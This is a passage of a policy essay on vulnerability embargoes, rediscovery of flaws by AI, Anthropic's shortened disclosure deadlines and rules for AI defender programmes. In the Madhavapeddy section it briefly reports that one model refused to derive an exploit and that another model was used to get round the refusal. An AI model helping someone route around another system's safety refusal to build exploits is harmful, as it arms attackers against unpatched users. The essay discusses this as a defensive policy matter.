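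It also matters who rediscovers the flaw. Codenomicon reported Heartbleed after rediscovering it, so OpenSSL knew the secret was no longer safe. An attacker would have kept quiet, and the embargo would have seemed intact while users were under attack.

The timing of each notice also matters. Suppose the risk of a leak builds up evenly over the 90 days, and ten organisations hear on the first day. If the other 90 never hear, the secret lasts the full 90 days about 37% of the time. Telling them in the last week lowers that to about 34%, while telling them on the first day lowers it to about 15%.

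### How often people now find the same flaw

Rediscovery happened before AI, and its rate varied from flaw to flaw. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) estimated the daily chance of rediscovery in Chromium and Firefox. Its results suggested that flaws were easier to find in development versions than in stable releases, because people tend to find and fix the easy ones early. A single value of r is therefore too high for some flaws and too low for others.

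Maintainers say duplicate reports became much more common in 2026. In a statement that Willison (2026) quoted in April, Willy Tarreau, who helps handle reports to the Linux kernel's security team, said the team used to get two or three reports a week. By spring it was getting five to ten a day, most of them correct. Tarreau said different people were now reporting the same bug "on a daily basis", which had never happened before. Later that month Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at Red Hat, reported that independent groups using AI had found the same flaws during embargoes.

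A rough estimate of r comes from Samba, a program for sharing files between different operating systems. Samba developer Douglas Bagnall (2026) estimated that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs were reported to the project more than once. He did not say over what period. If all the duplicates arrived within 90 days, r would be about 0.0045, a little under half the rate in the example, and the small circle's advantage would be 36 points. The true rate is probably higher, because the project's developers can count only the people who report what they find.

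In tests, AI models have often failed to rediscover flaws. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave three models the files containing six flaws linked to Anthropic's Mythos. GPT-5.5 found two of the six, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. The test dates from May, before Anthropic released a public model of the same class as Mythos, so it is weak evidence of what outsiders can find now.

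Cheap models can also find many flaws when run repeatedly. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested ten small or inexpensive models on flaws that AI had already found, again supplying the right files. Repeated scans found more flaws, and splitting the same number of scans among different models found still more, because the models missed different flaws. All ten models found the same 21 flaws, 18 of them in JavaScript or PHP code, and none found another 11, nine of which were in C.

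Linux, OpenSSL and Xen are written mainly in C, so their flaws may stay secret longer from people with cheap tools. But the kernel team's daily duplicate reports show that C offers limited protection against people with better tools or more patience. A project should probably not rely on 90 days of secrecy for a flaw that AI found, though it might reasonably expect a week or two.

### Madhavapeddy and the ten-minute probes

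In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge and a maintainer of the programming language OCaml, was helping to repair cohttp, an OCaml library for web servers and clients. Willison (2026) recounts in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* that about ten minutes after a proposed fix appeared in public, Madhavapeddy's website began receiving requests that tried the kind of attack the fix was meant to prevent. The requests contained disguised instructions to move up out of the folder a website is meant to serve. A vulnerable server that follows them may expose private files.

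Madhavapeddy had thought it reasonable to release such a fix within a week or two. He concluded that automated programs were watching public code for signs of security fixes. Attackers also try this old trick on websites at random, so the timing suggests but does not prove that the fix prompted the requests. Willison's account does not mention a successful break-in.

Madhavapeddy's own experiment is stronger evidence. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes his finding that his AI agents could work out the exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about". Claude Fable refused the task, so he used DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker who had heard the same rumour could have used the flaw well before the public patch, and Anthropic's safeguards would not have stopped them.

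This case supports both sides of the argument about small circles. It suggests that r is high, which makes long embargoes less useful. But if a rumour is enough to find the flaw, a recipient can now give away the secret just by naming the affected program, so p is higher too. If p rises from 1% to 2%, the small circle's advantage with 90 days of rediscovery grows from 22 to 28 points, which is still about half what it was when leaks were the only danger. A notice that gives small hosts only a date and a product name is also riskier now, so it should go out days rather than weeks before publication.

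According to a reader's summary in the comments on Schneier's post, Madhavapeddy said that small maintainers lacked access to the strongest models and asked Project Glasswing to let the OCaml team in. He also suggested developing fixes in private, releasing updates continuously, and using network providers to block attacks on sites that have not updated. Private development would have hidden the cohttp fix from whoever was watching, but would also have made it harder for other OCaml developers to help.

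### Anthropic cuts its deadlines

On 16 November 2026 Anthropic shortened the time it gives maintainers before it publishes a flaw. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets out the changes, which apply to reports from 1 January 2027.

| | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| High and critical flaws | 90 days | 30 days |
| Other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
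| Wait before involving a coordinator if a maintainer does not reply | 30 days | 15 days |
| Wait between a patch and full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |
| Flaws under active attack | 7 days | 7 days |

Reports already in progress on 1 January keep their old deadlines. Anthropic had let some serious reports run past 90 days without publishing them. It is giving the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days before publishing those reports on its dashboard.

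Anthropic argues that the old deadlines were based on the assumptions that people needed months to write fixes and that nobody else was likely to find the same bug in the meantime. AI models can now help with fixes, and Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve. It gave no figures, though the reports from Linux and Samba are consistent with this.

The arithmetic supports a shorter embargo. If the embargo lasts 30 days instead of 90 and the chance of a leak falls in proportion, the vulnerability stays secret 72% of the time with 10 recipients and 53% with 100. Secrecy is therefore more likely with 100 recipients for 30 days than with 10 for 90 days. Anthropic could shorten the embargo, tell more organisations and improve the odds of secrecy.

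Fixing the flaws in time is harder. By early November, Anthropic knew of patches for only about one in eight of the flaws it had reported to open-source projects. If that share doesn't rise, many flaws will become public before anyone can install a fix.

Other vendors also show few signs of working faster. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI's role in finding vulnerabilities, examined 1,417 notices from the Zero Day Initiative, which gives vendors 120 days to fix a flaw. In every year from 2016 to 2026, the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days. In the most recent quarter it was 148 days, but that figure covers only six weeks and 28 fixes.

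Those medians may partly reflect the deadline itself. A vendor given 120 days may start late and finish just in time, in which case a 30-day limit would speed up some repairs. *SoK* found that Chrome fixed bugs faster when the report named an AI system, so a well-funded team can work faster. It also found that the time from disclosure to attack had not noticeably shortened, which is somewhat reassuring for people who install updates late.

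Anthropic makes an exception and agrees on a timetable with the vendor if a flaw affects software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, or requires a change to a technical standard. A flaw like Meltdown would need such an exception, since FreeBSD took about 81 days to write and release its first fix. The new limits also don't apply to unreviewed findings, such as those from OSS Scanner.

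These exceptions are sensible, but they leave room for bargaining. A large vendor has staff who can explain why an update will take four months, whereas a volunteer may not know they can ask for an extension. Anthropic could reduce this advantage by publishing how many extensions it grants and to what kinds of organisation.

### Valsorda and Red Hat on the value of secrecy

Filippo Valsorda, who once led the security team for the programming language Go, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that AI has changed the bargain between finders and maintainers. Finders used to offer a rare insight into a flaw and keep it quiet until a fix was ready. In return, maintainers owed them a quick reply and credit. Now, he says, AI is as good at finding flaws as almost any researcher, and both maintainers and attackers can run it.

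Valsorda therefore thinks confidentiality and coordination matter much less than they did. Attackers can ask their own model instead of waiting for a report to leak. The scarce resource is the time to work out which findings are real, and outsiders whom the maintainers don't already trust can't help much with that. When curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month, he first thought this went too far, but by the time he published his essay in June he no longer had an argument against it.

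He admitted in a footnote that not just "anyone" could yet run the best models, but expected open models to catch up within one to three months. Madhavapeddy's use of DeepSeek in August fits that forecast, at least for a search that starts from a hint.

Valsorda's point about sorting real findings from false ones is also a reason to keep some reports secret. An attacker whose model has produced a thousand possible flaws does not know which ones are real. A leaked embargoed report identifies one that experts have already checked, and may include an exploit, so it saves the attacker the sorting work that Valsorda considers scarce.

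Willy Tarreau (2026) went further than Valsorda in practice. He wrote that embargoes now work "against security" because users stay exposed to anyone who finds the same problem. He removes unnecessary details from the description of a fix, then adds the fix to the public code and releases it. In theory, this gives nobody a head start. But Yves-Alexis Perez, who works downstream, replied that it also hides important fixes from people like him, who cannot study every change and "definitely miss things" without a warning. Copy Fail had just shown how much harm a missed fix can do.

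Bagnall saw a reason to keep coordinating fixes even if secrecy fails. In the same message about Samba, he wrote that AI makes it easier to turn a patch or an announcement into an exploit. A distributor that is two weeks behind therefore leaves its users in more danger than it would have ten years ago. On this view, private notice is meant to get everyone ready to release fixes on the same day, and a few days of secrecy may be enough for that.

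Red Hat also defends coordination. Fox (2026) argued in October, in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, that AI's speed cannot replace a process built on people and trust. A Spanish version, MuyLinux's *La comunicación responsable en la era del “Vulnpocalypse”* (2026), explains that experts must still confirm each finding, judge its real effect, write a reliable fix and advise operators. Maintainers, distributors and operators need clear information and time to protect users.

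Red Hat has an interest in this process, since it receives private notice through the distributors' list and sells early fixes through Lightwell. But the company is right that repairs depend on people working together. Work on Meltdown sped up once engineers from different companies could talk. This supports trust between the people doing repairs, but it does not show that they need three months of secrecy or that the group must be small.

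Trust is also a weak safeguard when breaking an embargo brings valuable publicity. In November, Space Rogue (2026) complained in *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit* that a security company had published details of a serious flaw about six hours before the vendor released its patch. Space Rogue works for Semgrep, another security company, which had received less than 24 hours' notice and used it to add protections to its product and prepare messages to customers. Breaking that embargo didn't require AI, but only hours were lost because the embargo was nearly over.

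### Who gains from a shorter embargo

The photo-printing example in the first section shows the trade-off. The library's maintainers had a fix on day 24, distributors needed two weeks to adapt it, and everyone published on day 45. Suppose instead the finder sets a limit of 30 days, and the maintainers send the fix to distributors as soon as it is ready.

| | Published on day 45 | Published on day 30 |
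|---|---|---|
| Distributor with private notice releases its fix | Day 45 | Day 38 |
| Distributor without notice releases its fix | Day 59 | Day 44 |
| Hospital, a customer of the first distributor, installs the fix | Day 80 | Day 73 |
| Days the hospital is exposed to a public flaw | 35 | 43 |

The excluded distributor gains most, finishing 15 days earlier and narrowing its gap behind the favoured distributor from 14 days to six. The hospital gets its fix a week earlier but spends eight more days exposed to a publicly known flaw. Whether it is better off depends on how likely an attacker was to find the flaw during the embargo. The longer embargo protects the hospital better if rediscovery is rare, but if rediscovery is common, the hospital was already in danger before publication and gains from the earlier fix.

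Large organisations can be as slow as the hospital. Complex companies take 40 to 90 days to test and install updates, according to Cyber Magazine (2026). When an embargo gets shorter, operators inside it lose preparation time, and a power company that needed two months' warning may get two weeks. Anthropic waits 30 days before it publishes full technical details, but this gives such operators only limited help because attackers can study the patch. Operators that never had private notice lose no preparation time under a shorter embargo, provided the fix is ready on the day of publication.

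Small maintainers have the least spare capacity to handle reports. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains rclone, a tool for copying files to and from cloud storage, said on Hacker News that the project received about 20 security reports through GitHub in its first ten years and more than 40 in one month this summer. About three-quarters of those 40 needed attention, or roughly one a day. If each had a 30-day deadline, he would have to keep up that pace indefinitely or see unrepaired flaws published. Anthropic promises to include a patch where possible and to agree on a manageable pace before it sends a project many reports, but other finders have made no such promise.

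Long embargoes are also hard on volunteers. Jeremy Stanley of the cloud software project OpenStack wrote in April that his team's private process was "bursting at the seams", even with a 90-day limit. Bressers (2026), in *Dear Open Source Developers*, says secrecy creates extra work because a maintainer can't use the project's public code repository or automated tests for the fix, can't ask the community to review it, and has to remember who knows about which flaw. Bressers thinks most leaks happen because somebody forgets a step.

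In October curl moved reports of low and medium severity to its public bug list, and Bressers urged other projects to do something similar. Nobody gets a head start under this rule, so there can be no favouritism, but attackers can read about a flaw before anyone has fixed it. Bressers acknowledges that leaving a critical flaw public for months might help attackers, and he calls his own predictions speculation. For minor flaws the tradeoff seems reasonable, because volunteers who spend less time on secrecy have more time to fix the serious ones.

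Shorter embargoes do not remove the advantage of good contacts, and could increase it. When an embargo lasts five days, an overlooked distributor has no time to hear of it and apply, so only organisations already on a list are likely to get advance notice.

The maintainers of Wasmtime, which runs programs written for the web outside a browser, discussed this choice in May. Their public announcements of coming security releases had in practice become invitations to ask for the patches early. They considered replacing the announcements with a standing private list (Fallin and Schneidereit, 2026). Chris Fallin warned that such a list tends to grow, and Till Schneidereit suggested reviewing it regularly from scratch. Regular reviews could also let the maintainers add newcomers before the next emergency, when nobody will have time to consider them.

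## What the cases have in common and what AI defender programmes can take from them

The first five cases below concern particular flaws. Project Glasswing concerns early access to a model that finds flaws.

| | XSA-7 (Xen), 2012 | Heartbleed, 2014 | Meltdown and Spectre, 2017–2018 | Copy Fail, 2026 | PHP2Shell, 2026 | Project Glasswing, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the recipients | Xen's security team | Probably Google, then OpenSSL and Red Hat | Mainly Intel and Arm | Nobody | PHP's maintainers, with OpenAI and Wiz | Anthropic |
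| Rule | At least 300,000 guests for large users | None published | No common rule | The kernel team warns nobody | None published beforehand | Number of people an attack could harm |
| Longest known head start | 56 days | 17 days for Google, 7 for Cloudflare | 216 days | None | Weeks for some vendors, 4 days for Chainguard | 182 days before others could apply |
| Who was left out | Small hosts | Ubuntu, Amazon, Yahoo | NetBSD, OpenBSD, Joyent, CERT/CC | Distributors | Unclear, perhaps small hosts | Most small vendors and hosts |
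| Early installation | Rule unclear | Yes | Yes, at Amazon | Possible for anyone who read the public code | Yes, for firewall rules | No published limit |
| How secrecy ended | Agreed date, six weeks late | A second finder reported it | Outsiders studied public patches | The finder published an exploit | Forum leak | Anthropic widened access in stages |
| Known harm | Six more weeks without a public fix | Slower recovery at Yahoo and elsewhere | Waits of 57 and 70 days for two BSD projects' users | Attacks within two days | 24 firewalls compromised | None documented |

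The length of a head start is a poor predictor of harm. Nobody had private notice of Copy Fail, which came with a working exploit that anyone could run, and attackers were using it within two days of publication. By contrast, no attacks through Meltdown are publicly known.

The harm from PHP2Shell is also hard to attribute to the embargo. By 22 October, the day after the fix came out, Cloudflare had counted millions of attempted attacks, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). Six days later, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported the 24 compromised firewalls and a breach of a network linked to the US government. If those firewalls ran PHP themselves, their owners had to wait for the maker to build the fix into an update. It would then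 matter whether the maker was among the nearly 100 vendors told early, but nobody has published that list.

### Why the same groups keep hearing late

Existing contacts probably determined who heard of Heartbleed early. FreeBSD joined the Meltdown embargo at Christmas through its contacts, while NetBSD heard nothing. OpenAI and Wiz used their contacts to reach large cloud hosts that PHP's maintainers didn't know. Access to AI scans can also depend on contacts. The PHP Foundation had PHP scanned with Mythos earlier in 2026 through Alpha-Omega, one of the security groups that Anthropic funds. A volunteer who maintains a library alone, without a foundation, is less likely to know whom to ask.

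Contacts don't fully explain who learns of flaws early. Google's incident response team worked for the same company as the people who found Spectre and still heard about it 45 days late. Anthropic's models found flaws in OpenBSD by searching its code, which required no prior relationship with the project.

Another cause is that nobody keeps a shared list of who knows, which is probably why nobody noticed that Google's response team had been left out. Even the tools maintainers use for private reports don't help much. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) warns that a private advisory on GitHub, where many projects keep their code, has no field for an embargo or a disclosure date.

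PHP2Shell only partly fits the pattern. Vendors in the disclosure group shared a Slack channel, so they could see one another's reports, but Chainguard and a board member of the foundation still disagree about who heard of its early release. Members can also misuse a shared list. In 2012 a member of Xen's list claimed other members' support when it lobbied for a later disclosure date.

There is weaker evidence that small projects were left out because they could not sign legal terms. The Linux security team cannot sign confidentiality agreements, which may be why company lawyers left kernel developers out in 2017. But NetBSD and illumos seem never to have been offered an agreement before Meltdown became public, and finders distrusted OpenBSD because of when it published fixes. Contracts may matter more in AI defender programmes, because the companies that run them control access to the model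 and can require a signature.

Finally, some users have no vendor responsible for warning them. Joyent, for example, wrote its own operating system. A bank that builds Xen from source cannot join Xen's list, and a host that still offers PHP 7.4 has to adapt the fix itself. In each case, everyone who sends notices can reasonably assume that someone else will warn these users. The Linux kernel team stated that assumption when it said its role ends once a fix is public.

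Having no private notice need not be disastrous, however. The web host Reclaim Hosting begins its account, *Reclaiming the PHP2Shell* (Jadin, 2026), with the public announcement of 20 October, which suggests that it first heard of the flaw then. It reports that it put temporary protections in place the next day and patched all its shared and managed hosting within a day of the release. It moved managed sites on PHP 8.1 or older to a supported version instead of adapting the fix. A host whose customers depend on the old version could not have done that so quickly.

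### Governments and coordinators

In 2018 US-CERT learned of Meltdown from the news, and the first official advice was to replace the processor. In 2026 CISA had an alert ready on the day PHP released its fix, with advice that people could follow.

OpenAI's plan brings in governments at the third of five stages, after the organisations that write fixes and prepare protections. This partly satisfies both Google's Linton, who wanted to tell only people who could help solve the problem, and CERT/CC's Manion, who wanted governments warned earlier.

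The change has been uneven. Finland's national centre knew of Heartbleed four days before it became public because a Finnish company had found the flaw, while the White House learned of it when the public did. CERT/CC notified vendors of Copy Fail a week after the exploit came out.

Neutral coordinators have gained less than governments. In the PHP case, OpenAI and Wiz did much of what a coordinator would normally do, and Zorz mentions no stage for one in OpenAI's plan. A government agency can't easily fill this gap, because its aim is to warn its own country, while a coordinator also checks which vendors have been left out. Some companies will also worry that an agency might pass a flaw to colleagues who use it for spying, as Soghoian said after Heartbleed.

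It is also unclear which governments should be told. Zorz names the American bodies that OpenAI and its partners approached over PHP but refers to the others only as international partners. A country with no ties to OpenAI is in much the same position as a small hosting provider with no ties to a chipmaker.

Early notice to governments also did not prevent disruption. Constantin reported that Japanese banks went offline over PHP2Shell, although officials there knew of no successful attack. Germany's security agency, the BSI, said on 22 October that the flaws were harder to exploit than expected. If a coordinator had been able to circulate that assessment before the release, some organisations might have kept their services running. But they would have had to trust it, and the later break-ins show that the flaws were dangerous.

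### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers that sell products with digital elements in the EU to notify authorities of flaws that attackers are exploiting and of severe incidents that affect a product's security. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page sets out the deadlines.

Suppose a firewall maker learns at nine o'clock on Monday that someone has used a flaw to break into a customer's device. It has to send an early warning by nine on Tuesday and a fuller notification by nine on Thursday. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. For a severe incident, it is due a month after the fuller notification.

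The maker sends all this through one online platform, run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a report normally goes at once to ENISA and to a national response team, usually the one in the country where the maker takes its security decisions. That team then passes it to the teams in other EU countries where the product is available.

The duty begins only when there is reliable evidence that an attacker has exploited the flaw in someone's system without permission. Meltdown would not have met that condition, so even if the Act had been in force in 2017, Intel could have kept its embargo without telling any European authority. The attempted attack on PHP that Amazon recorded on 17 October would not have met it either, unless it succeeded. Copy Fail probably would have, because CISA listed it as exploited on 1 May. A manufacturer that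 learned of this the same day would have owed an early warning by 2 May, four days before CERT/CC notified vendors.

Small operators do not receive reports from the platform. They may benefit indirectly, because national teams can inform the public if necessary and ENISA adds fixed flaws to a public database. Article 14 of the Act also requires the manufacturer to tell affected users about an exploited flaw and what they can do about it. A hospital that bought a commercial firewall should therefore hear from its maker, but a small host that gets PHP from a volunteer's packages may have no manufacturer that is required to warn it.

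Part of that gap may close later. From 11 December 2027 the reporting duty will also cover open-source stewards, organisations (often foundations) that support open-source software intended for commercial use. The duty will apply only to the extent that they are involved in developing the products. ENISA also plans to accept voluntary reports from anyone, including reports of unexploited flaws, but the platform cannot yet take them.

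The Act also allows reports to be kept within a small group. In "particularly exceptional circumstances", the national team that first receives a report may delay sharing it with other countries or withhold it from them, including at the manufacturer's request. If the manufacturer invokes this exception in its 72-hour notification, ENISA gets only part of the information at first. This can prevent a leak, but a hospital in one country then depends on a decision by an agency in another.

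### Rules for AI defender programmes

The cases suggest seven rules. None would be new to everyone, since some existing programmes already follow parts of them.

| Rule | Who already meets it, at least in part | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the criteria for admission and notice | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program; OpenAI's five-stage plan | How Glasswing chose between similar applicants |
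| Give a neutral coordinator a seat | Anthropic, if a maintainer does not reply | A permanent seat in any of the programmes |
| Report flaws in shared code upstream | Patch the Planet; Anthropic and OpenAI for their own findings | A published duty on Glasswing's partners |
| Release each fix to everyone at once | Patch the Planet and Akrites, as a general aim | Lightwell and Athena serve members first |
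| Limit early installation and marketing | Akrites, through its secrecy rules | Published limits in Glasswing; any clear marketing rule |
| Set a date for the end of exclusivity | Athena, with 30 days for fixes | A date for Glasswing or Lightwell |
| Publish afterwards who was told | None fully | Names, dates and reasons |

### Criteria and a coordinator

Publishing criteria is not enough. Xen published the criteria for joining its list, but hardly any small hosts joined until an embargo was already under way. An AI programme would have to look for applicants before an emergency, perhaps through groups that small operators already belong to, such as MS-ISAC, a public-sector group that OpenAI works with.

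An impostor can also learn from public criteria what to fake. This matters more for a model than for a list like Xen's, because an impostor could use the model to find many flaws. But a company can publish its criteria and keep its checks private, and it can offer new members scan results before it gives them direct access.

Including a coordinator in the embargo would have made the most difference in the Meltdown case. CERT/CC keeps contacts for many vendors, and if Intel had shown it the list of recipients in November 2017, it could probably have identified the BSD projects as missing. It could also have prepared sensible public advice.

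Speed is the main difficulty with using an outside coordinator. OpenSSL tried outside coordinators and found them too slow for embargoes of a few days, and there are now far more disclosures to handle. According to Barnes, Chainguard's Lorenc says his company has been working through hundreds a day for three months. No coordinator could relay all of those, but one could review the list of recipients for the few flaws that affect many vendors, with a day or two to suggest additions. The maintainers would still decide who is on the list, and notices would not have to go through the coordinator.

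The coordinator's independence is also a problem, because CISA now runs the platform that many coordinators used. A company that sells worldwide might prefer a coordinator outside the United States, or a choice of several. Manion had doubted that one global body could cope.

### A duty to report upstream

Heartbleed is a good test of this rule because the dates are known. Google had fixed its own servers by 21 March 2014 but did not tell OpenSSL until 1 April. OpenSSL then planned to publish eight days later. If Google had been obliged to report within three days, OpenSSL would have heard by 24 March and, at the same pace, could have published on 1 April, a day before the earliest evidence that Codenomicon knew of the flaw. OpenSSL might then have kept to its plan of warning distributors two days ahead instead of publishing in a hurry.

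The same duty could overwhelm maintainers today. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November 2026, describes one automated run that confirmed 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, each of which could let an ordinary user take control of the machine. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. In spring the kernel's security team was getting five to ten reports a day, so 948 at once would equal three to six months of reports. PHP's team has published 15 CVEs since July but has also worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

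So the duty to report should also require a partner to confirm the flaw first, check whether someone has already reported it, and include a tested patch where it can. OpenAI's run also produced patches for all 948 flaws, and the company says that kernel maintainers are fixing them quickly. OpenAI also says that Trail of Bits, as part of Patch the Planet, has built tools that projects can run themselves to sort reports and remove duplicates. If maintainers still need reports to arrive more slowly, the partner can agree on a pace with them and send the most dangerous flaws first.

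Both AI companies already accept a version of this duty for themselves. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws that OpenAI finds in other people's software, whether by reviewing the code or by using the software. Neither that policy nor Anthropic's binds a bank or cloud company that finds a flaw with their models. The simplest remedy would be a clause in each partner's contract requiring the partner to tell the maintainers within a few days.

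### One release time

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass attacks began shortly after PHP released its patches. Anyone whose distributor was not ready that day would have been in immediate danger. This is the best reason to publish a fix only when the main distributors can publish theirs too, and it is why Chainguard's six-hour lead angered PHP's maintainers. The fix for Copy Fail had been public for four weeks, but most users could not install it, which shows that the rule has to cover distributors' packages as well as upstream code.

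A single release time makes everyone wait for the slowest participant. Vendors that are ready have to leave their customers exposed, and the wait may be long if one distributor supports a dozen old versions. A programme could limit this by fixing the date in advance and letting slow vendors catch up afterwards. Those vendors' customers would still be exposed after the release date, but they would know that the date did not depend on who had paid.

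Deciding when to end an embargo early is harder, as Chainguard's dispute with the PHP Foundation showed. Barnes argued that if reports of probing were enough to end an embargo, none could hold, because someone is always probing. AI defender programmes could adopt the standard in the Cyber Resilience Act, which requires reliable evidence that an attacker has exploited the flaw in a real system. Members would have to bring that evidence to the whole group, and if it met the standard, everyone would publish together.

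Members-first programmes such as Athena and Lightwell would have to give up part of what they sell to follow this rule, but they could at least follow it for fixes that subscriptions did not fund.

### Installation and marketing

A ban on installing fixes before disclosure would treat everyone alike, but it would needlessly leave many people exposed. Amazon had protected almost all its servers by the time Meltdown became public. If it had waited, its customers would have been at risk while it restarted those servers, and Joyent's customers would have been no safer.

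Xen's practice is a better model. Xen states in each advisory whether members may install the fix early, and the same rule applies to small and large hosts. AI programmes could also require partners to report a flaw in shared code upstream before installing their own fix. In the earlier example of the library that unpacks compressed files, the partner could still protect itself by day 3, but it would have to report the flaw first instead of staying silent for five months.

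Outsiders would struggle to check this because they can't see what a cloud company runs on its own servers. The company that runs the model could help, because it may have records of when a partner's scans found a flaw, but partners might object to having their private code examined this way. Partners could instead state in writing when they found and reported each flaw and when they installed the fix. This would be less intrusive but easier to falsify.

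After Heartbleed, Cloudflare emailed customers to say it had protected them a week early. That email is the obvious test for any limit on using early access in marketing. OpenSSL banned such pitches for a time.

The case against a ban is that customers need to know whether they are safe, and that publicity is often the only reward a finder gets. A reasonable limit would let a company say that it has installed the fix and what customers should do, but not that it heard about the flaw before its competitors. Finders would still get credit. Announcements also need to be accurate. In 2018 Thune and Walden raised with CERT/CC the problem that imprecise language could give companies and users a false sense of security (Senate Commerce Committee). Theori's claim in 2026 that most major distributions were already shipping the Copy Fail fix had that effect.

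The limit should also apply to the companies that run the programmes. A count of flaws found by a new model is useful research, but it also advertises the model, and a company that profits from such counts has a reason to value finding flaws over fixing them.

### An end date and a public record

The Meltdown embargo had an end date, but Google moved it twice, from August to January. The usefulness of an end date therefore depends on the rule for changing it. Xen now leaves such changes to its security team.

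Nobody can know in advance when wider access to a model will be safe. If Anthropic had promised in April to release Mythos to the public in October, it might have had to break that promise or arm attackers. It could more safely have promised a date by which comparable defenders could apply, or at least have their code scanned. Anthropic later offered both, but organisations outside the programme could not plan for either. Fixes need a firmer deadline, because they eventually have to reach everyone who uses the code. Athena's 30-day deadline may be too long, but a hospital or a regulator can at least hold Chainguard to it.

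With a public record, Congress could have seen in 2018 who had known of Meltdown and when. For each flaw, the record could list who was told, when and by whom, what role justified telling them, and whether they could install the fix early. Somebody would have to keep this record from the first day, because the usual reporting tools do not keep one.

Some recipients would have good reasons to object to being named. Lenovo and Alibaba faced suspicion in Washington merely because they had been told about the flaws, and a company that expects the same might decline notice that its customers need. A list of organisations that regularly learn of secret flaws is also useful to spies. But Xen and the linux-distros list already publish their members, and an attacker could guess most of the names anyway. A programme could publish the names a month after the fix, and identify volunteers by role if they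 preferred.

Such a record would settle questions that are still open about PHP2Shell. A small host could see whether a competitor of its size had heard in September, and the volunteer who packages PHP for many Linux servers could compare the date he heard with Chainguard's.
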